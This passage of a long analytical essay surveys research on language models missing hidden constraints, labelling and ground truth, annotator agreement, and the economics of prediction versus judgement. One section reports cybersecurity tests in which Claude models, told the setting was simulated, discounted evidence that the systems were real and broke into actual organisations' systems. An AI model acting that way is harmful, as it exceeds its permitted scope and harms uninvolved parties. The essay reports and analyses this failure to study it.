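| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

The best models come close to the human score of 0.867, and DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly exceeds it. The human score is somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues discarded questions on which the same human raters disagreed.

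Every model applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones, which is the opposite of what the original question suggested. An assistant at a waterworks would make a similar error if it blamed a loose sensor for every doubled reading. It would still get full marks on a test in which the sensor was always loose.

The models still often missed car-wash-type constraints, where some object has to be at the destination. *p*A averaged 0.73 on these questions and at least 0.92 on every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

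In a broader test of 14 models, Li and colleagues also varied how strongly a question hinted at the wrong answer. Average accuracy was 70.0% with strong hints, 76.1% with medium ones and 84.3% with weak ones. The hidden constraint was the same each time, so the models were giving weight to hints that should not have affected their answers.

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) varied a short common-sense maths problem without changing its structure or difficulty. Accuracy still fluctuated strongly, even in reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, though less than in other models.

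### Constraints that a model encodes but doesn't use

When a model recommends walking to the car wash, either its internal state doesn't reflect the need for the car, or it does but with too little effect on the answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for evidence of each possibility in the models Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input, to determine whether the model had just processed a question with the hidden constraint or one without it. On scenarios outside its training data, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models therefore encode the difference between the two kinds of question, but a probe can find information that a model never uses.

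The researchers used activation patching to test whether a model used the constraint. They ran the model on a version of the question that stated the constraint explicitly and saved its internal state at one layer. Then they ran it on the original question, replaced its state at the same point with the saved one, and checked whether the answer changed.

Patching a single layer in Qwen3-14B raised the average log-odds in favour of the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78, or from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. The same operation on questions without the constraint changed the log-odds by only −0.84. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching a single layer on the original question changed them by −0.07. So the constraint can affect Qwen3-14B's answer if its internal representation is strong enough, but it has almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B at the layer tested. Patching several layers at once might have worked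 in GPT-OSS-20B.

For premise 4, these experiments support the conclusion that at least some of the failures come from poor weighting rather than missing knowledge, because the decisive fact was available inside the model. The experiments covered only two fairly small models, so they can't establish how common this is.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, created a harder test called SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 tasks contains an impossible premise, along with an average of six distracting numbers. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in an open funnel. The question gives the funnel's dimensions, the maximum load, the worker's walking pace and the charge per trip, then asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The right response is to point out that the sand would run out of the funnel.

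Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because they selected the tasks to make models fail. They tried each candidate task on strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the model failed, the task could go into the test. If the model pointed out the problem straight away, another program rewrote the task to hide it better.

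In the test, models avoided fewer traps as the number of distracting figures rose, for all four kinds of impossible premise. Some models pointed out the problem but did the calculation anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of its answers.

Wu and colleagues took such answers from four models and asked the models, in a separate question, whether the impossible premise could be true. The models gave a sound objection in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it, which fits the probe experiments. However, the researchers repeated only the questions where the model had already noticed the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 raised no objection at all in 31.1% of its answers, and this experiment doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge in those cases.

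### Whether instructions help

The three studies disagree about whether a simple instruction is enough to make a model use relevant knowledge it already has.

In SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible raised GLM-5.1's success rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that instructions to think step by step or list the preconditions barely improved the answers when a constraint applied, and made them much worse when it didn't. In the later experiment with 100 carefully checked pairs, the instructions made little difference in either direction. Only one of the twelve combinations of a model and an instruction produced a clear improvement, raising *S* by 0.041.

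The pairs explain part of the disagreement. Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. An instruction to look for impossible premises could raise the score by helping a model recognise them, or simply by making it object more often. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would need a possible version of each task, such as one where the worker has a bucket.

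In the paired experiment, Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. Its *p*A hardly changed, so the instruction would have looked harmless in a test with only hidden constraints. But *p*R rose by 0.31, and *S* fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. The instruction had made the model behave as if the constraint almost always applied.

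Grading may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the earlier study, a language model graded the answers. Li and colleagues later tested such a grader and found that telling it about the hidden constraint made it mark 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint was absent. A similar fault could have exaggerated how much instructions seemed to hurt performance. The paired experiment avoided this by having models choose between two labelled options, so it is the best evidence so far. Still, it covers only four models and a few instructions, and choosing between two actions is a different task from rejecting an impossible plan.

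Stating the missing fact helps more with models that tend to overlook it. Adding a clause stating the constraint improved Llama 4 Scout's results by 16 percentage points more than adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. For the stronger models, the gain was at most 7 points. An operator who suspects that a particular fact matters could therefore mention it to the model, but the operator would already have done the difficult part, which is judging which fact is relevant.

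The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026, so the scores don't cover GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Improvement between generations can be quick. In Wunderlich's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose driving in four out of ten attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in all ten. But the original question is now famous, and later models may have trained on discussions of it, so unfamiliar pairs would be a better test of the current models.

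### Evidence that the surroundings were real

A more serious failure of weighting occurred during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a model got into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers those cases and a fourth. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

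The models had to weigh the statement in their instructions against what they found as they worked. The statement came from the people running the test and would normally have been true, but some of what the models found indicated that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted this evidence and carried on with their tasks.

As with the car wash, the model had the decisive information but gave it too little weight. The mistake is easier to understand in these circumstances, since a person whose employer has announced a fire drill may also be slow to believe that smoke is real. But being told that an environment is simulated is only a reason to expect that it is, and strong enough evidence should override that expectation. Carrying on was also riskier than stopping to ask, because it could harm an organisation that had no part in the test, while asking would only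 have delayed the test.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond these four. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting how often a model came across similar evidence and stopped. A good test would also give the model the same instructions in both real and simulated surroundings. A model that treated every simulation as real would never make this mistake, but it would also refuse to take part in legitimate tests.

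## Labelling: who decides what a reading shows

Anyone who tests a model on questions like these needs an answer key, and most training on labelled examples needs one too. Researchers call it the ground truth, meaning the labels they treat as correct. The term comes from remote sensing, where it refers to measurements taken at ground level instead of interpretations of data from far away. For the pump, the ground truth could be what a mechanic finds inside the housing. When the question is whether a message is abusive, there is no comparable physical evidence to inspect, so the ground truth is what certain people answered when researchers asked them.

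### How people make a ground truth

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) sorted private Instagram messages into two categories, harassment and not harassment. Seven labellers were told to look for targeted harmful behaviour and not to read too much into slang, emojis or ordinary disagreements. They saw each message with the ten messages before it. Two people labelled every message separately and agreed 97.2% of the time, and a third person settled the rest. A wider definition or a longer stretch of conversation would probably have changed some of the labels, and so changed what a model trained on them would learn.

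Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth depends on choices like these and is reliable only for some situations and purposes. One of their examples is a 1981 data set on mushrooms, labelled from a field guide, which classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as "poisonous" and doesn't record which ones they were. If some of them are edible, a model that correctly labels them edible is marked wrong. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain was right 74% of the time, and a new model that used five broader kinds was right 92% of the time. The choice between the two sets of categories depends on which distinctions matter for landing a rover, and neither set is the true one.

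Högberg and colleagues reject the views, common among developers, that an expert labeller is an oracle who is always right or a sensor that neutrally records what is there. Radiologists disagree about the same scan, and one radiologist may judge it differently on another day. Developers can average out a sensor's random errors, but if two experts use different criteria, averaging their labels only mixes the criteria.

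Högberg and colleagues are right that ground truths are human constructions, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. A mushroom is poisonous or harmless however it is labelled. People choose what the labels should record, and physical facts then determine most of the correct labels for mushrooms and bearings, though not for harassment.

### A box around a truck

Many self-driving cars use lidar, a scanner that measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. To train the software, annotators draw a box around each vehicle in the resulting cloud of points. *Annotating sensor data or reality*, a blog post by Kognic, a company that sells such annotations, explains why this is difficult. Highly reflective surfaces look larger than they are, so stray points can appear beside a truck. Vehicles can also look stretched because they move during the scan. If a scan takes a tenth of a second,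 two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 30 metres a second, get 6 metres closer before it finishes.

The annotator can fit the box to the laser points or to the truck they believe is there. Software that has to learn how much room a truck takes up needs the second kind of box. Drawing it requires knowledge that isn't in the scan, such as how long trucks usually are and how this scanner distorts them. The same points are compatible with two different boxes, which supports premise 1.

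Kognic had different annotators label the same stretch of motorway twice. They saw the vehicles from behind. The boxes they drew rarely differed by more than 30 centimetres in width or height, but some differed by up to 80 centimetres in length. The labels depended more on the annotator where the scan contained less information. Kognic concludes that a trained person must check every annotation. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its argument doesn't rule out a program learning to make the same corrections.

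### The same comment with and without its conversation

Researchers can measure how much context matters by having people label the same item with and without it. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, did this with 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of online workers saw only the comment, and a separate group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless.

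Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. Workers labelled 8,018 tweets with the preceding tweets visible, and about three months later workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without them. Workers judged 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. The two studies may differ because of their material. A polite sentence on Wikipedia can be a jibe in context, while friends on Twitter often swear at each other without meaning harm.

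Swear words stood out to the workers. The correlation between a tweet containing a swear word and being labelled "abusive" was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Tweets from long conversations were the least likely to be labelled abusive, though part of that difference appeared even when the workers couldn't see the conversation.

A changed label doesn't prove that the context was needed. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examines 1,070 tweets from this data set whose labels had changed.

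| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| The context was needed | 55% |
| The label without context was a mistake | 21% |
| The tweet was unclear either way | 14% |
| The context misled the workers | 10% |

Only one of the researchers sorted the tweets, so these shares depend on one person's labels. They imply that context was needed to correct about 7% of all the tweets. They also count against a strong version of premise 5, because some people made worse judgements when they saw more of the situation.

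Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues followed up with 10,000 online comments in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), and again found that about 5% of yes-or-no labels changed when people saw the context. "Keep the hell out", for instance, looks hostile until one learns that the previous poster had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". The share of people who found a comment toxic changed for 34% of comments, but this figure probably exaggerates the effect of context. Ten people judged each comment without context and five others judged it with context, so some shares would have differed anyway.

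Because such comments are rare, a model can ignore context and still score well on an ordinary test. When Xenos and colleagues also gave an existing toxicity detector the previous post, it made smaller errors only on comments where context had clearly changed people's judgments.

### True and false alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, and an average of 187 alarms per bed per day were audible. Four nurse scientists then reviewed the 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They judged 88.8% to be false and could not decide about 15 alarms.

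The nurse scientists followed a written protocol for what counted as proof. An alarm for a stopped heart was true if the patient's blood pressure fell to almost zero at the same moment, and false if any of seven electrical traces showed a heartbeat. In one case, six traces looked like a dangerous rhythm but the seventh was normal. Drew and colleagues suspected the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen showed only two traces, neither of them the normal one. The nurse scientists could therefore correct an alarm that someone with only the screen would have believed, though a nurse at the bedside could also have looked at the patient.

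One patient produced 45% of the alarms judged, so the false alarm rate could be quite different in another month or hospital.

Even a true alarm may not require action. Apart from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines don't call for treating shorter ones. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions therefore needs labels that show whether an alarm requires action, rather than whether it is true.

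*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to produce that second label for millions of alarms at a Berlin hospital. Doctors and data scientists wrote rules for a program to apply to patient records. An alarm counts as actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support within 30 minutes or made certain changes to medication within 15. This is a proxy label, because it depends on what the staff did, not on what the patient needed. If everyone missed a serious alarm, the program would label it as not actionable. The records also contain mistakes, including 53,875 of 230,711 changes to ventilators or their settings that staff wrongly recorded as happening while the machine was on standby.

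### Agreement beyond chance

To check the labels in San Francisco, two nurses judged each of 300 randomly chosen alarms, and they agreed on 95% of them. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who almost always answer "false" will usually agree even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

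Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two people agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each person assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two mechanics label the same 100 pump readings.

| | Second mechanic: fault | Second mechanic: no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanic: fault | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First mechanic: no fault | 5 | 85 | 90 |
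| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 readings, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "fault" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the readings and "no fault" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, compared with 0.86 for the nurses. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each mechanic had used both labels equally often and they had still agreed on 90 readings, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

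Agreement between labellers, measured by kappa, can fall sharply when a question calls for more interpretation. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, two physicians read the same patient records. Their kappa was 0.96 for whether a clinician had acted on an alert, 0.85 for the type of action, and 0.45 for the clinician's reason for leaving the treatment unchanged. In *Evaluation of Video-Assisted Annotation of Human IMU Data*, Hoelzemann, Bock and Van Laerhoven had 15 people label motion-sensor recordings with the help of video. Kappa against the original researchers' labels averaged 0.95 for workouts and 0.55 for laboratory work, where people confused pouring, stirring and mixing. Experience with sensor data made little difference.

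Kappa measures consistency between annotators, so it can't detect a mistake they all make. Two annotators who both include the stray laser points will agree perfectly on a box that is too wide.

### Mistakes and reasonable differences

You can't tell from a low kappa why people disagree. *Agree to Disagree* (Pretnar Žagar) describes an experiment in which colleagues chose up to three of 67 values for each passage about AI from parliamentary speeches. Agreement was mostly poor, partly because of the task itself. The list contained both "compassion" and "empathy", and the annotators were unsure whether to label only the speaker's own values. Clearer instructions could fix that. But in one passage, a British MP who hates driving defends driverless cars against colleagues who enjoy it, and "independence" could describe either side, so an annotator who assigns it to one of them hasn't made a mistake.

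Annotators sometimes lack the information they need to choose a label. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) could not tell whether one speaker was swearing at people in jest. Hiring more annotators wouldn't have helped, because none of them would have heard the rest of the conversation.

Strict instructions can also produce agreement by ruling out some reasonable interpretations. For *HateDay* (2024), a data set of tweets, annotators had to follow a detailed definition of hate speech, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Such agreement is useful for counting hate speech consistently, but it doesn't show that other readers would accept the definition. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) focuses on posts where they might not accept it. These posts contain no slurs and look like comments on policy or culture, but people with experience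 of the group concerned could plausibly read them differently. If only one annotator in five has that experience, a majority vote will usually discard their interpretation.

One alternative is to keep the spread of labels. Xenos and colleagues used the share of annotators who found a post toxic as its label. If three out of ten did, the label is 0.3, and a common training method then reduces the quantity

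−[0.3 log *p* + 0.7 log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the model's probability that the post is toxic. This is smallest when *p* is 0.3. The majority's label would be 0, and training on it would push *p* towards zero, as if nobody had objected. Xenos and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on shares produced better toxicity detectors than training on majority labels.

A share of 0.3 could still come from three careful readers or three careless ones. *Activating the Annotator* therefore also asks annotators to explain each label in at least 50 words. Högberg and colleagues suggest creating several ground truths for the same task and testing a model against each. This would show how much the model's score depends on whose labels the developers used.

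### Language models as labellers

Researchers can give language models and people the same written instructions and compare their labels directly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The labellers were 13 language models, 165 online workers and the three researchers, doctoral students who did not discuss difficult cases with each other. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than the online workers did. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided the students. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people, and between people and models.

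These were yes-or-no questions about written text, and the models could agree with the three students and still be wrong. But if the models had been missing some aspect of context that all the students could recognise, they should have disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other.

Language models have done better than most people at some labelling tasks. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people and more than 40 language model setups decide whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The annotators' majority vote was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person, at 95.7%, did better than Kimi K3. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that models did better than non-experts at labelling some kinds of evaluative language.

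People are still ahead on other labelling tasks. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model's agreement with human annotators was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between the humans. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites an experiment in which people marking the exact words that are wrong in a translation agreed with each other more than with models. Models also tend to give the wrong positions for the words they mark, which is more a clerical error than a failure to understand the context.

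Even an accurate labeller can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. For example, two parties might each have 1,000 sentences in their manifestos, 300 of them about the economy. A model misses 10% of the first party's economic sentences and 25% of the second's, perhaps because the second party uses less familiar terms, so it finds 270 for the first and 225 for the second. About 95% of its labels are correct, but a standard test would show a statistically significant difference between the parties when there is none.

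Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels produced by language models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Most of these errors were missed effects. They also found that someone who tried several models and rewordings of the instructions, then reported only the most convenient result, could have "found" an effect in 94.4% of the cases where there was none and reversed the direction of a real effect in 68.3%.

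Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But small samples miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

The 31% is hard to interpret, because Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong when it differed from the one that human labels supported. Nakamura and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether the model was wrong, the human was wrong, or the text had two defensible labels. Some of the 31% may therefore come from errors in the original labels. Such errors don't explain why changing the model or the wording could reverse a result, since opposite results can't both be right. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label the texts, sending any they disagree on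 to people, and reporting a range of results that allows for the remaining ambiguity.

### What people still contribute

Models can label many kinds of text, and they now match trained annotators on tasks that depend on context. The claim that only people can label therefore holds today only for particular tasks, and labelling provides no evidence that it holds in principle.

The source claim is easier to defend. The University of Cambridge's *Labelling* (2024), a set of lecture notes, treats labelling as a kind of programming, in which people use each label to specify how the system should behave in similar cases. On this view, a trained model reproduces judgements that people have already made. That is plausible for "abusive", because the label has no meaning apart from how people react. It is less plausible for the pump, because a bearing can be worn whatever anyone thinks, and a later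 breakdown could provide the label without anyone's judgement.

People's opinions can be the standard even when a model is better than people at predicting them. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that models can often predict a group's average opinion more accurately than human annotators can, including members of the group, whose individual views may be far from the average. The model's prediction is still correct only if it matches what the group thinks.

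Models are also taking over some of the work of writing instructions. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models revised the instructions for a labelling task after experts gave feedback on a few difficult cases. The revised instructions worked better than ones the experts had written by hand. Hartmann found that people's explanations of the cases they disagreed on were also valuable because they exposed inconsistencies in the categories themselves. A model that applied those categories perfectly would have repeated the inconsistencies. At the waterworks, someone still has to decide whether a worn bearing that will last another six weeks counts as a "fault", which depends on how the waterworks will use the label.

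## Valuation: how much each outcome matters

To decide whether to stop a pump with a worn bearing, the waterworks needs to know how likely the pump is to fail and how bad a failure would be. Vibration readings are evidence only about how likely it is to fail.

Suppose a model estimates that the pump has a 0.3 chance of failing tonight. Stopping it for an inspection costs £10,000 and prevents the failure. If a spare pump is ready, a failure costs £20,000, so keeping the pump running has an expected cost of 0.3 × £20,000 = £6,000. That is less than the cost of an inspection, so the pump should run. If the spare is away for repair, a failure costs £100,000 and the expected cost rises to £30,000, so the pump should stop, even though the readings and the prediction are the same.

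In general, continuing to run is cheaper when the chance of failure is below the cost of stopping divided by the cost of failure. This threshold is 0.5 with the spare and 0.1 without it, so using a better model to revise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4 would not change either decision.

The cost of failure also determines how much a better model is worth. With a perfect model, the waterworks would stop the pump only on the 30% of such evenings when it was going to fail, at an average cost of 3 across all such evenings. That would save 3 per evening when the spare is ready and 7 when it is away.

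### Machines that predict and people who judge

Three economists at the University of Toronto have built a theory of AI on this distinction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, describe a decision-maker who chooses the action *x* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(θ | *s*) × *u*(*x*, θ)

Here θ is a possible state of the world, such as "the bearing is worn", and *s* is the signal that a prediction provides. *P*(θ | *s*) is the probability of the state given that signal, and *u*(*x*, θ) is the payoff of the action in that state. The sum covers all the states. Economists usually assume that people already know *u*. Agrawal and colleagues assume that people have to work it out, which takes time, and they call this process judgement. (It is a much narrower use of the word than most philosophers would accept.)

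Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank is certain that the payment is genuine or fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. In another example, a machine gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Somebody still has to work out what a biopsy would be worth in each case, and they leave open whether a radiologist is the best person to do it.

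An example with invented numbers shows how prediction and judgement depend on each other in their model. There are two equally likely states. A safe action is worth 6 in both. A risky action is worth either 10 or 0 in each state, with equal probability until somebody works out which.

| What the decision-maker has | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | 6 |
| Perfect prediction only | 6 |
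| Judgement only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

Perfect prediction alone is worthless here. Someone who knows the state but not the payoff expects the risky action to bring 5, so they still choose the safe one. With judgement alone, they take the risk only if it brings 10 in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. With both prediction and judgement, they take it whenever it brings 10 in the actual state, which happens half the time.

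These figures assume that judgement takes no time. When it does take time, prediction has a further benefit, because people need to think only about the state that the machine predicts. Better prediction therefore usually makes judgement more valuable. The exception in the model is when people judge so quickly that they would have thought about both states anyway.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, so their model is not evidence for it. Their reason, given in 2018, was that AI had no way to work out what people value, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That reason concerns the technology of the time, so it supports the assumption for 2018 but has to be checked again for later systems.

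### When a machine can take over the judging

Even in 2018, Agrawal and colleagues thought people could build some of their judgement into machines. In their view, self-driving cars are possible because it is fairly easy to specify what a car should do once it has predicted which situation it is in. They speculate that whether people can program their judgement depends on how often a situation arises. In common situations, people have learned what to do and can program it. In very rare ones, nobody can do better than a default such as "stop", which a machine can follow too. People are most useful in the situations in between, which are predictable enough to be worth thinking about but too unusual for anyone to have settled on a rule. Each time people decide such a case, they create a record that others can study and perhaps turn into a program, so fewer kinds of cases could need a person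 over time.

Suppose that over several hundred evenings when the spare was away, the waterworks manager stopped the pump whenever the estimated chance of failure was above 0.1. A program could copy this rule. It could also infer that the manager counts a failure as a loss of 100, because stopping the pump is a loss of 10 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. The inferred value is more useful than the rule because the program can apply it to conditions under which the manager has never made a decision. If a new inspection method reduced the loss from stopping to 5, for example, the program could work out that the threshold should fall to 0.05.

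In a later article, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the distinction to explain who gains from AI. They discuss a call centre where an AI tool raised the productivity of new and low-skilled staff by 34% and barely affected the most skilled. They argue that skilled staff had mainly been better at predicting which reply would work, and the tool could now do that for everyone. They expect the opposite pattern in work where mistakes have serious consequences and good judgement is scarce, but accept that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce.

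Their revised theory, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) set out in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divides judgement into two skills. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgement is noticing that there is something to improve, as when an operator sees the ladder against the pipe and realises that it needs attention. If a worker spots an opportunity with probability γ in each round, gains *M* from each one, and stops after failing to find one, the expected total is

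*V* = γ*M* / (1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 can expect to gain *M* in total, and one with γ = 0.8 can expect 4*M*. A tool that increases *M* therefore helps the second worker four times as much. In this theory, opportunity judgement always makes such tools more valuable. Payoff judgement does so only if people don't cut their effort so much in response that their results get worse.

The 2025 theory is more pessimistic about full automation. Developers have to specify an automated system's judgement in advance, and Agrawal and colleagues argue that the system can't adapt it to the context as a person can. They represent this by multiplying the human γ by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.9, γ falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the expected total from 4*M* to about 2.6*M*, because a small disadvantage in spotting opportunities compounds over time.

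This part of the theory is premise 4 in mathematical form, and it has the same weakness. Agrawal and colleagues define the multiplier so that it can't exceed 1, which rules out a machine that notices more than the person. With a multiplier of 1.1, the same formula gives 7.3*M* and favours automation. Fixed parameters don't justify this limit either, since a language model with fixed parameters can still weight a fact differently in different contexts. The multiplier has to be measured for each task.

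More recent research has made the boundary between predicting and valuing less clear. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, show that training a model to be as accurate as possible overall is generally not the best policy, because its value depends on the decisions people make with it. For example, imagine two models that monitor a pump over 100 evenings, ten of which have a real fault. Model A catches six faults and raises two false alarms, while model B catches nine and raises 15 false alarms. Each alarm leads to a stop that costs 10.

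| | Mistakes | Total cost if a failure costs 20 | Total cost if a failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 160 | 480 |
| Model B | 16 | 260 | 340 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is better for a waterworks with no backup. Whoever trains the model therefore has to make some assumption about how bad a failure would be before the model makes any predictions.

### Inferring values from behaviour

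The program inferred a failure cost of 100 from the manager's decisions by assuming that the manager minimises expected cost. A manager who exaggerates risks, reacting to a 10% chance of failure as if it were 50%, would stop the pump on the same evenings while putting the cost of a failure at only 20.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is very general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. All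 of these explanations fit the manager's behaviour:

| How the manager decides | What the manager wants |
|---|---|
| Minimises expected cost | To avoid a failure (cost 100) and a stop (cost 10) |
| Minimises expected cost but exaggerates risks | To avoid a failure (cost 20) and a stop (cost 10) |
| Always picks the worst action for the goal | To have a failure (worth 100) or a stop (worth 10) |
| Acts the same way whatever the goal | Nothing |
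| Picks whatever is most rewarding at once | To follow exactly this pattern of behaviour |

The third explanation fits the manager's behavior, though it looks absurd. A perfectly irrational manager who wanted failures would run the pump when a failure was unlikely and stop it when one was likely, just as a rational manager who feared failures would. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying it to the reversed goals gives −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel.

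More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A machine that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm, since it might try to bring about what the person most wants to avoid.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the original. The explanations in the last two rows of the table are among the simplest, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour. So a preference for simplicity doesn't solve this problem, although it can make learning possible in an orderly world despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

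Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these trivial ones. Their main reason is that it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even without the conjecture, choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish someone's goals from the exact opposite goals.

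### Assumptions that make inference possible

To infer what someone wants, an observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose the spare is away and the chance of failure is 0.3, so that stopping costs 10 and running on costs 30. If the scale of the noise is 10, the values are −1 and −3, and a manager who wants to avoid these costs stops the pump with probability

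*e*⁻¹ / (*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³) = 0.88

A manager with the opposite goals would stop the pump with probability 0.12. Each stop in these conditions therefore multiplies the odds that the manager wants to avoid failures by about 7.4. A few such evenings would rule out the reversed explanation.

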